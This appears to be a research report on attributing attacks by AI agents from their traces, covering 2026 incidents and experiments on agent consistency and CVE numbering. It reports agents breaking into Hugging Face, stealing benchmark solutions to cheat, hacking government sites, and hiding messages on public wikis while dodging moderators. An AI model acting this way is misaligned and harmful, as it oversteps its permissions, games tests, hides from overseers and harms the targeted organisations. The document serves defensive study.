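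When an agent breaks into an ordinary company network, most of its actions belong in ATT&CK rather than ATLAS, under the same technique numbers as a human intruder's actions.

### The pyramid of pain

The "pyramid of pain", a diagram the security analyst David Bianco drew in 2013, shows why defenders value techniques so highly. It ranks the things a defender can detect by how hard they are for attackers to change.

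| What the defender detects | What the attacker must do to avoid detection | Bianco's rating |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Change any part of the file | Trivial |
| IP address | Connect from another address | Easy |
| Domain name | Register another name | Simple |
| Traces on the network or computer | Find out which trace gave the attack away and alter it | Annoying |
| Tool | Find or write another tool and learn to use it | Challenging |
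| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn another way of working | Tough |

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It changes completely if one byte of the file changes, so a list of known bad hashes goes out of date quickly. CME's test for variants made its numbers nearly as specific as file hashes. Under its rules, malware needed a new number if an attacker changed one byte of its code.

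Techniques are at the top because attackers tend to keep working in ways they know. Microsoft's *Beyond the ransomware* (2026) follows Storm-2570, a criminal group that has used four kinds of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group's tools and techniques after breaking in remained consistent. A defender looking only for the ransomware would have had to start again each time the group switched, but one who knew the group's habits could have caught it before it locked any files. Bianco had human attackers in mind, and it is an open question whether an AI agent, which does not have to practise a new method, would keep to its techniques in the same way.

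Technique numbers last because they are general, but this also means they cannot show whether two attacks share a cause. Two break-ins that both involve T1110.001 may have nothing else in common. A longer list of matching techniques is better evidence of a shared cause, but intruders with the same goal will often take similar steps on similar networks.

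## What traces offensive AI agents have left

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face investigated the attack using traces left on its own systems. OpenAI, which was testing the models behind the agents, had records of the agents' reasoning and actions. Both companies published their findings, so readers can compare what the victim worked out about the agents with what the operator knew.

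### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it used a language model to sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described many thousands of actions spread over sandboxes, which are temporary, isolated computers. The channel that carried the attacker's commands to hijacked machines kept moving between public services. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, apparently running on a scaffold built for security research. It did not know which model the system used, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

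A victim normally has only the records on its own systems, but while fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had taken over as a base. The company's technical timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's first attempts to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which also deciphered most of the code that the agents had encrypted.

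The agents carried out 7,677 of these actions on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. No person could keep that up all day, but an ordinary attack script could, so the pace is good evidence of automation but poor evidence that an AI agent was involved.

The agents' route through the network was not distinctive either. They read secrets from a machine that processes datasets, ran their own code on it, and used stolen credentials to reach other systems. Elastic, which sells security software, called this path familiar and said its existing detection rules watch for such behaviour. Elastic has an interest in saying so, but Hugging Face also thought the agents had followed a standard pattern once inside.

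One trace was more specific. OpenAI writes in its technical report that an agent installed a small program on the hijacked machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. A defender could look for the same interval in other attacks, but it would identify only the program, which a different agent or a person could also run.

### How two companies found they had the same case

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit flaws in software. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials,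 and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The two companies connected their cases through indicators of compromise. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have recognised the agents from Hugging Face's description of their behaviour, although some staff had seen related behaviour before. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a software package server as a message board, and in late June responders traced similar activity to ExploitGym. A shared name for this behaviour would probably not have helped much, because the message board was inside OpenAI's network and Hugging Face mostly saw other parts of the operation.

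OpenAI's records also show that a trace can mislead defenders about which model produced it. A research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the activity, but some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these reproduced an exploit developed by the research model's agents and used it against a different Hugging Face machine. On 19 July, agents running a third model found keys and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. A defender who took the exploit or the code as evidence of the research model would have identified the wrong model in both cases.

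Even with OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders needed several visits to study the agents' behaviour. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. According to METR (2026), they returned twice in August, the second time because OpenAI had offered a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out that their data was incomplete.

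### Finding similar agents on other websites

A less destructive case is better evidence that people can recognise agents by their habits. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., September 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were searching the web to answer questions, and they shared answers on a small German wiki. They also tried to exploit flaws in the wiki's software.

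Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that agents started posting lists of links on the wiki on 24 May and that a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". A fixed script is very unlikely to have done that, so the backup copies are much better evidence of an AI agent than the number of edits.

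*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped after the wiki received visits that researchers tied to the company. The names were weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, since anyone can choose an account name. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

Within hours of the first report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the report's data to another AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and reused phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. By then, Von Arx and colleagues had added ten sites to their own report.

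This is close to how people might use a behaviour identifier. Somebody described a pattern, and strangers volunteered to look for it and found more examples within days. But most of these examples were only a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company. Agents also read one another's posts, so two agents that use the same odd phrase may have visited the same page.

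Von Arx and colleagues thought the wiki agents were probably a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. Yet both groups left messages for other agents on services intended for something else. Agents used files on OpenAI's package server in May, wiki pages from late May, and directory names on the package server in July. A list of agent behaviours could record these as one behaviour or three. CVE covers the package server's flaws but none of these behaviours. The release notes for a repaired version of the server list eight CVE IDs (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

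### Traces of a task

The files the agents targeted at Hugging Face revealed more about them than their methods did. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to cheat by stealing the solutions. OpenAI's records support this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved any of a set of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

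Investigators used the same kind of evidence to explain a wave of traffic to government websites. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government sites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read public information from the Census Bureau and from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, seen private information or changed anything there.

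On the same day, the AI research lab Transluce reported that agents, apparently also from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Much of its evidence came from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages on request. The agents had sent their requests through this archive, which recorded them. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found more than 200,000 requests to the department's site on 17 June. In one request, the agents tried to get around the site's filters by adding a piece of database code. In the 40 seconds before, they had entered odd values for the number of a US state, such as −1 and 999.

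More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of these, 99.6% had a combination of year, measure and states that matches a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test from Google. The question is which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. The agents had apparently not been told to hack anything and were looking up a statistic.

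The question identifies the task but not who set it, because anyone can run a public test on any model. The tag suggests an operator, although someone else could have added its three letters. Together with OpenAI's admission about other government sites, the question and the tag make a fairly good case that these were OpenAI's agents.

On 28 May and 9 June, the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, in connection with divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attacks, all apparently unsuccessful. As in the American case, the agents used Arquivo.pt, searched for obscure facts and probed for security flaws. Cable and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but they are more cautious than in the American case and do not confidently attribute it to the company. A behaviour identifier could help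 here by letting investigators refer to the pattern without naming a culprit.

A second set of records comes from urlquery.net, a web security service that agents used to reach parts of the internet they could not reach directly. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) identifies 30,000 scans that potentially came from agents, the earliest in November 2025. It links at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

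The task again helps to connect the records. The scans show agents targeting the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. On 21 June, an account called ResearchHelperY on the German wiki asked other agents for exact figures from the same institute. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), who work for the security company Asymmetric Security, reproduce this message in *Rogue Agents Investigation*. They spent 48 hours on the case and used only public data. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the team counted 55 targeted websites.

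Some records had been erased or were inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive information. The public data is also skewed towards agents that used archives and scanning services. Other agents would appear only in the logs of the websites they visited, which outsiders cannot usually read.

Agents built on other companies' models have behaved similarly. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists a case from October 2026 in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past bot checks while taking public tests. Transluce's volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded. In two other October cases, one involving code split across 42 web addresses, the volunteers could identify neither the model nor the operator.

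### Attacks directed by people

OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack any of these organisations. Criminals and spies deliberately use agents to attack, and the AI company whose model they use may see more of the operation than any victim does.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign by GTG-1002, a group linked to China. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets, according to a wiki entry titled *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, and critics disputed how it had measured this. Any such figure depends on what one counts. If an agent scans 1,000 addresses and a person makes four decisions about what to do next, the agent performs more than 99% of the actions, but the four decisions may matter more. A victim could not calculate the share,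 because the person's instructions to the agent never cross the victim's network.

The same wiki entry describes an attack on nine Mexican government targets, in which a single operator used two AI platforms over about seven weeks. Gambit Security disclosed the case after recovering materials that belonged to the attacker. As in the Hermes Agent campaign, the investigators had much more evidence than a victim's logs would provide.

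Defenders sometimes conclude that an attacker is an AI agent without knowing which one. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The attacker exploited CVE-2026-39987, a flaw in the programming tool Marimo, and copied a database in under an hour. Sysdig judged that an AI agent had led everything after the initial break-in. The traffic came from 11 IP addresses, so a defender who sorted events by address might have mistaken one intrusion for several.

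Malware that queries a language model while it runs, such as LAMEHUG, can leave a different trace: a connection from the victim's computer to the model, which the victim may be able to see. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, also contacts a model from the victim's computer, even though the hourly rewriting that Google saw gives its file a new hash each time. Plenty of legitimate software contacts language models too, so a defender would need to know which program made the connection and why. When an agent runs on the attacker's own computer, its requests to the model do not pass through the victim's network.

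### What a trace can identify

| Trace | What it may identify | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of actions a day | Automation | Ordinary scripts can be as fast |
| Backup pages made in response to a moderator's deletions | An AI agent | A person could do the same |
| A planted password that comes back shortened | A scaffold | Several models can run on one scaffold |
| Requests that match a question in a public test | A task | Anyone can run the test |
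| The same credentials and storage account in two investigations | An operator | Intruders share and steal accounts |
| A tag or account name that refers to a company | An operator | Anyone can write one |

None of these traces identifies a model, though models may well differ in how they attack. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, some took unauthorised actions on the open internet. Scientific American reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and that one running GPT-5.6 Sol took only a couple. But this is a difference in frequency, which a company can't measure from a single break-in.

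Agents in the same incident can also behave in opposite ways. Some agents that found OpenAI's message board recognised that the others were hacking real infrastructure and refused to take part. In later tests, OpenAI found that the scaffold and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. One model in two configurations could therefore produce attacks that look like the work of different models.

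## How far an agent's behaviour changes with prompt, model and scaffold

Conventional automated attacks tend to repeat themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that every machine in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, attacks in the same way, so defenders can stop them all with one shared signature. An agent's behaviour can vary from one attack to the next, depending partly on chance and partly on the prompt, model, scaffold and target.

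Researchers have mostly measured the effects of prompt, model and scaffold in agents that answer questions, handle office tasks or write code. Few experiments repeat or vary an attack while holding everything else fixed, so many conclusions about offensive agents are inferences from these other agents.

### Identical runs

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should choose the most likely word every time.

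Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that each required facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agents had three tools, for finding a document, reading it and submitting an answer. Each model tried each question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Over ten tries at the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in between.

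A smaller test varied the temperature, using 20 of the questions and five runs at each setting. At zero, Claude and Gemini took the same steps every time, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 distinct sequences and Llama 2.3. Gemini had also looked almost perfectly repeatable at the normal temperature, but Mehta then found that the cloud service was not fully applying that setting. An outside observer could easily mistake this effect of the hosting service for a trait of the model.

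Some parts of an agent's behaviour vary more than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between two runs averaged 0.87 for which tools the agent used and in what order, and 0.69 for the details it gave each tool, such as search terms and dates. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because two runs that use different tools at the same step also lose points for details. The agents' final written answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. An agent's choice of tools therefore seems a better basis for a signature than the details it gives them, and the exact wording of its answers seems worse than either.

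*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) provides the best evidence on attackers. Erdem ran four models against the same decoy server 100 times each, with the same prompt and scaffold. The server had three weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could access and that held a file of credentials. The models labelled each step with a phase of the attack, and Erdem counted the distinct sequences of phases. In 100 runs each, GPT-4o-mini produced 98 distinct sequences, qwen2.5-coder:14b produced 69, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced 48. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is not comparable, because Erdem accidentally ran it at a higher temperature and service outages cut short 39 of its runs.

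The count of 98 different sequences comes from a very strict measure. GPT-4o-mini took about 24 steps per run, and a single extra step is enough to make a new sequence. Its choice of first target was much more consistent, and it attacked the file server first in 82 of the same runs. A signature based on the first target would have worked fairly well for recognising the agent, while one based on the whole sequence would have failed.

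Published success rates are a poor guide to how much an agent's behaviour changes. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents five times on each task and found that their actions could change while the benchmark score stayed the same. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that coding agents can also arrive at the same correct repair through different ways of inspecting, editing and testing the code. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), rewarding consistency during training made agents more repeatable. The amount of variation can therefore change between versions of a model, which could make the next version easier or harder to recognise.

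### The wording of the prompt

Four of Yagubyan's tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Get me ready for the investor call." Agreement about tools was 0.89 on the clear tasks and 0.79 on the vague ones, while agreement about details was 0.72 and 0.52. The vague tasks were separate tasks rather than reworded versions of the clear ones, so wording may not explain the whole difference. If the same holds for attackers, agents with detailed instructions should be easier to recognise from one run to the next.

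In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt of an attacking agent while keeping the model (Claude Opus 4.6) and the scaffold fixed. Each of their five prompts told the agent to imitate a real hacking group as ATT&CK describes it. With each prompt, the agent attacked two simulated networks and faced each of two AI defenders once on each network, for a total of 20 attacks. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, which developed the scaffold.

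They report that the prompt made no difference to how the attacks began. In all 20, they say, the agent scanned for computers, looked for services running on them, and tried to guess passwords. The count of 20 may be slightly too high, because their table lists eight techniques for one of the attacks and scanning is not among them.

Balassone and colleagues report that the imitated groups became distinguishable later in the attacks. Their example for the Russian group APT28 is "pass-the-hash", logging in with a stolen, scrambled copy of a password without unscrambling it. But their table also shows this technique under the prompts for three of the other four groups. They also ran each combination of prompt, network and defender only once, so a difference between two prompts could just as well be the kind of variation Erdem saw between identical runs.

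On the network where the agent got furthest, between 55% and 80% of its techniques appeared in the ATT&CK profile of the group it was imitating. This is limited evidence of successful imitation because the profiles overlap. For instance, all five include the three opening techniques.

Changing the prompt can greatly affect what an agent concludes, even if its first steps stay the same. In *Rouxii* (2026), changing only the context prompt raised an attacking agent's rate of correct judgements about the same evidence from 19% to 97%. OpenAI's tests with ChatGPT's prompt and scaffold suggest the same.

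### The model

The four models Erdem tested tended to choose different first targets. GPT-4o-mini and qwen usually attacked the file server first, in 82% and 63% of runs. Gemini and Claude usually started with the web shop, which the prompt suggested attacking first, in 90% and 67% of runs. The models also tended to fail in different ways. Qwen declared the job finished too early in 52 runs, whereas GPT-4o-mini used up its 25 steps in 23 runs without breaking into all three services.

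Mehta found a similarly clear contrast in ordinary agents. Four models each attempted 50 programming tasks five times, in a scaffold that gave them only a command line. GPT-5 took 10.5 steps on average, Llama 27.9, Claude 53.3 and Gemini 81.8. A defender who counted steps could often tell GPT-5 from Gemini, but Llama would be harder to identify because its step counts varied so much between runs.

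Models from the same company can differ a great deal too. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, analysed public records of ten coding agents fixing bugs in open-source software. Four of them were successive versions of Claude in the same scaffold, SWE-agent:

| Model | Runs with at least two searches or file reads before the first edit | Runs with a test within five steps of an edit |
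|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 19% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 | 36% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 | 97% | 18% |
| Claude 4 | 100% | 0% |

"Edits first and tests straight afterwards" would have described the two older versions well but been useless for Claude 4. The 0% may partly reflect how Oderinwale labelled actions, because the newer versions did more of their work through general commands, which could include tests. The public records may also come from different releases of SWE-agent. Even so, the change is large. Bianco put habits at the top of the pyramid of pain because people find them hard to change, but an agent's habits may change whenever its operator switches to a new version of the model.

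Oderinwale also used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often agents performed each kind of action. For two agents with action frequencies *p* and *q*, the divergence is *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*), where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its actions. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the agents have no actions in common. The divergence between generations of one model family was 0.518.

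The difference in behaviour between Claude 3.7 and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller model trained on Claude 3.7's runs, was only 0.250. The smaller model had apparently learned some of Claude 3.7's patterns of behaviour. A defender who recognised those patterns might therefore attribute an attack to Claude when the attacker was running a model trained to imitate it.

These habits are quite recognisable, though, as long as the prompt, model and scaffold stay the same. A program that Oderinwale trained on the records matched unseen runs to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance, and did almost as well on tasks it had not seen. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) looks for more durable habits in 345,667 runs across many models, tasks and scaffolds. It keeps only features that are stable across tasks and differ between models, which is roughly what a signature for a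 model would need.

### The scaffold and its tools

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers to questions, partly because a scaffold gives the model much more input, and more complicated input, than a questionnaire does.

Claude 3.5 was the only model in Oderinwale's set that ran in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless. The divergence between the two was 0.533, slightly more than between generations of a model. This is a single pair, and two freer scaffolds might differ much less, because Agentless is an extreme case. It takes the model through a fixed routine and used 13 steps on all 300 tasks, while SWE-agent averaged about 33 with the same model. Oderinwale could predict the next action from the previous ones 82% of the time for Agentless and 50% of the time for Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent.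 A rigid scaffold therefore leaves an excellent signature, but one that identifies the scaffold rather than the model.

The evidence on attacking agents is thinner. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of PentestGPT, a scaffold for testing a system's security by attacking it. The older version ran Kimi K2.5 and relied on a person to type in its commands. The newer one ran Claude Opus 4.8, worked by itself and broke into all three test machines, two of which the older version never finished. But the model, scaffold, autonomy and memory all changed together, and Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot tell which caused the improvement.

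They did test one change by itself, giving each system notes on what it had already explored. Neither system became more successful, but the older one's reasoning time per step nearly tripled. A signature based on timing could therefore stop matching after an ordinary upgrade that made no difference to the results.

Memory may also help explain a difference between models in Erdem's experiment. Qwen took credentials it had found on the file server and tried them on the remote login in 57% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, but Gemini and Claude never did. The scaffold showed Qwen its whole history but showed the other models only about the last five exchanges, so Gemini and Claude may no longer have had the credentials in view. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini had the same limit. The order of attack probably mattered too, since Gemini and Claude usually tried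 the remote login before they had looked at the file server.

Balassone and colleagues made a preliminary check of their results in a second scaffold and a different simulated network. For two of the five groups, the agent's techniques matched the ATT&CK profile about as well as before. This is some evidence that behaviour survives a change of scaffold, but it covers only two prompts.

Deciding whether two agents have the same configuration can be difficult. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should record. A full description might include the agent's memory contents, its permissions, its links to other agents and the version of every tool, any of which could plausibly affect its behaviour. The paper lists as an open research question whether findings from one incident apply to others.

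### The target

The same agent left very different records on Balassone and colleagues' two networks. One imitated a technology company with about 20 computers, and the agent broke in all ten times, using between 16 and 41 techniques per attack. The other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with firewalls between their parts. There the agent took over no computers in nine of the ten attacks, and their table lists between 3 and 24 techniques. A signature that depends on the later stages of an attack cannot appear if the attack stops at the first firewall.

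The agent's behaviour may also depend on the defender. When imitating APT28 on the company network, the agent used 18 techniques against one AI defender and 41 against the other. When imitating APT29, it used 31 against the first and 16 against the second. Each count comes from a single attack, so some or all of these differences could be due to chance.

The target can also create a pattern that looks like an agent's habit. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agent took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing computers, and sent its commands through it. Nothing in the five groups' profiles suggested this. It was possible because Velociraptor was on the network with credentials the agent could find. The label "takes over the defender's management tool" might therefore describe the agent's preferences or, equally, the easiest route through that network.

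Erdem likewise warns that the models' preferences for the file server or the web shop might reverse on another target. In Mehta's experiments, however, the models ranked the same for consistency whether they were answering questions or writing code. Claude's number of steps varied least from run to run, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama.

### Testing whether a signature deserves a name

Anyone proposing a name for a signature should be able to say how often the signature appears in sessions by the named configuration, how often it still appears after one part of that configuration changes, and how often it appears in unrelated activity. Together with the base rate (the share of all sessions that come from the agent), these figures show how far to trust a match.

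In an invented example, a defender has records of 10,000 intrusions, 100 of them by one agent. The agent's signature appears in 80% of its intrusions and 2% of the others, so it matches 80 of the agent's intrusions and 198 of the remaining 9,900. Only 80 of the 278 matches, or 29%, are correct. If a model update then changes the agent's behaviour so that the signature appears in only 30% of its intrusions, 30 of 228 matches are correct, or 13%.

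The chance that a match is right is *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*), where *r* is the base rate, *a* is the signature's frequency in the agent's sessions and *b* is its frequency in other sessions. The table adds a second signature, also invented, that is rarer in other sessions.

| Invented case | Agent's sessions that match | Other sessions that match | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
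| Before the update | 80 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 29% |
| After the update | 30 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 13% |
| After the update, with a signature found in only 0.1% of other sessions | 30 of 100 | about 10 of 9,900 | 75% |

A 29% chance is 29 times the base rate, so it would help an analyst decide which sessions to examine first, although it would be a poor reason to name a culprit in public. The last row shows that a signature can remain useful after a damaging update if it is rare enough in other sessions. A higher base rate also helps. If the analyst looks only at sessions that already seem suspicious, and 10% of those are the agent's, a match with the original signature is correct 82% of the time before the update and about 63% afterwards.

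Suppose a defender knows that an attack came from either GPT-4o-mini or qwen, with equal probability, and sees it start with the file server. Given Erdem's results, the chance that it was GPT-4o-mini rises only from 50% to 57%, because qwen usually started there too. If the alternative were Gemini, the chance would be at least 89%. Erdem, Oderinwale, and Balassone and colleagues all compared agents with other agents, so none of them measured how often human intruders and ordinary scripts start with an open file server.

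Estimating these rates takes a fair number of runs. If a signature appears in eight runs out of ten, its true frequency could plausibly be between about 49% and 94%. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, and closer to 100 to detect moderate differences. Measuring how rarely a signature appears in unrelated sessions takes even more data. If a defender checks 300 such sessions and finds no match, the true rate is probably below about 1%, but in the invented example even a 1% rate would produce more false matches than correct ones.

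### Steps that the goal forces

One reason to expect stable behaviour is that an attacker's goal requires some of the steps. An agent that knows nothing about a network has to find out what is on it before breaking into anything. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats reconnaissance, initial access and execution (running the attacker's code) as essential to its attack scenario. It notes that execution can be done in several ways, so the method may vary even when the goal requires the step.

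The experiments on attackers partly support this. Balassone and colleagues attribute the shared opening of their 20 attacks to the agent's common set of tools and its lack of prior knowledge about the networks. Erdem's four models all first broke in early, on average between the fourth and sixth steps. But Erdem's prompt named the tools to use and listed the phases of the attack, and the scaffold directed agents to move on if they stayed in one phase too long. Some of the regularity may therefore come from the instructions and the scaffold rather than the goal.

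A small set of tools also narrows an agent's choices. When Mehta's models had three tools for answering questions, they averaged between 4.2 and 5.4 steps. With a command line and programming tasks, they averaged between 10.5 and 81.8. The tasks also differed, so the tools explain only part of this change. Attacking agents often have a command line, so results from agents with three or ten tools probably make attackers look more predictable than they are.

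Forced steps are also a poor basis for a name, because human intruders have to take them too. If a step appeared in all of an agent's sessions and in half of all other intrusions, seeing it would raise the probability that the agent was responsible from 1% to only about 2%. Such steps can help defenders notice an attack under way, and ATT&CK already numbers them. To distinguish one agent from another, a signature has to use choices that the goal leaves open, which are the ones most likely to change with the model or scaffold.

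There is moderate evidence that different attacking agents begin in similar ways, but very little evidence that their distinctive habits persist when the model or scaffold changes. Erdem's 400 runs cover one target and one prompt, and use models much less capable than those of late 2026. Balassone and colleagues' main experiment has 20 runs and one attacking model.

Pasquini and colleagues recognise certain scaffolds by a shortened password, which may be more dependable than most habits. It should be rare in unrelated activity because no attacker's goal requires it, and it does not depend on the model. It could still disappear if developers changed how the scaffold handles secrets.

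## CVE IDs and newer registries for AI agent flaws and incidents

No public list exists for numbering a signature such as the shortened password, even if the signature proves durable. Several lists do number flaws in AI agents or incidents involving them, and CVE is by far the largest.

### An ordinary flaw in agent software

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to programs called MCP servers. Mcp-remote is a small program that makes such connections. When it logs in to a server, the server sends it a web address to use. A malicious server could send an address that made the user's computer run part of it as a command.

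JFrog, a software security company and CNA, reserved an ID for this flaw on 23 June 2025 and published the record on 9 July. The record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. According to JFrog, the flaw could have let an attacker run any command on Windows, and version 0.1.16 fixes it.

CVE's rules easily fit the flaw in mcp-remote, which affected a range of versions of a product and could be fixed by changing the code. The flaw was in how mcp-remote handled an address, so it was present whichever model the user had connected.

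### How many CVE Records concern AI

Most AI-related CVE Records seem to describe conventional flaws like this one. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, with one agent proposing a label and another criticising it. The labels were "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" (traditional flaws in the software that AI systems are built from) and "Adversarial AI" (attacks on the AI itself).

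About 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) concerned AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340) and adversarial AI 0.52% (about 670). The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning, and some of NIST's categories had few records.

A share as small as 0.52% is sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the agents had mislabelled one in 500 ordinary records as adversarial AI, about 250 of the 670 would be errors. Maugeri recommends repeating the work with more advanced language models and with full advisories, which contain more detail than the CVE Records.

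The growth is probably real, though. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that, as of September 2022, only one known CVE entry discussed a flaw in a machine-learning model. That flaw let an attacker copy the model behind Proofpoint's spam filter and use the copy to get past the filter. Maugeri found that disclosures of this kind increased from 2024.

### Prompt injection as a counting problem

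In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Some prompt injection flaws fit CVE well. CVE-2024-3303, which is also in GCVE's database, covers a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a discussion or task). The record lists three ranges of affected versions, each ending just before a fixed version, and assigns the weakness class CWE-1427.

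Counting flaws is harder when the cause is a model's general tendency to follow instructions. If an assistant obeys instructions hidden in both emails and web pages, its supplier could stop it from sending out data after it has read an email, and deal with web pages later. That would make the flaws independently fixable, so they should get two IDs. But the supplier could also retrain the model to resist both, which suggests a single flaw, so the count depends on which repair the CNA has in mind.

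It is also hard to tell when such a flaw has been fixed. A filter might stop 95 of 100 known phrasings, but attackers could still use the other five or write new ones. If the assistant is an online service, its supplier may change the model without giving customers a version number to check.

Shared models also make it unclear how many IDs to assign. If 40 companies build assistants on one model, a CNA that treats the model as shared code would assign one ID, while a CNA that blames the way each assistant uses the model would assign 40. The same injection might do nothing in a chatbot without tools but steal files through an assistant that can read them. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that when image recognition confuses red with green, the mistake matters much more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout.

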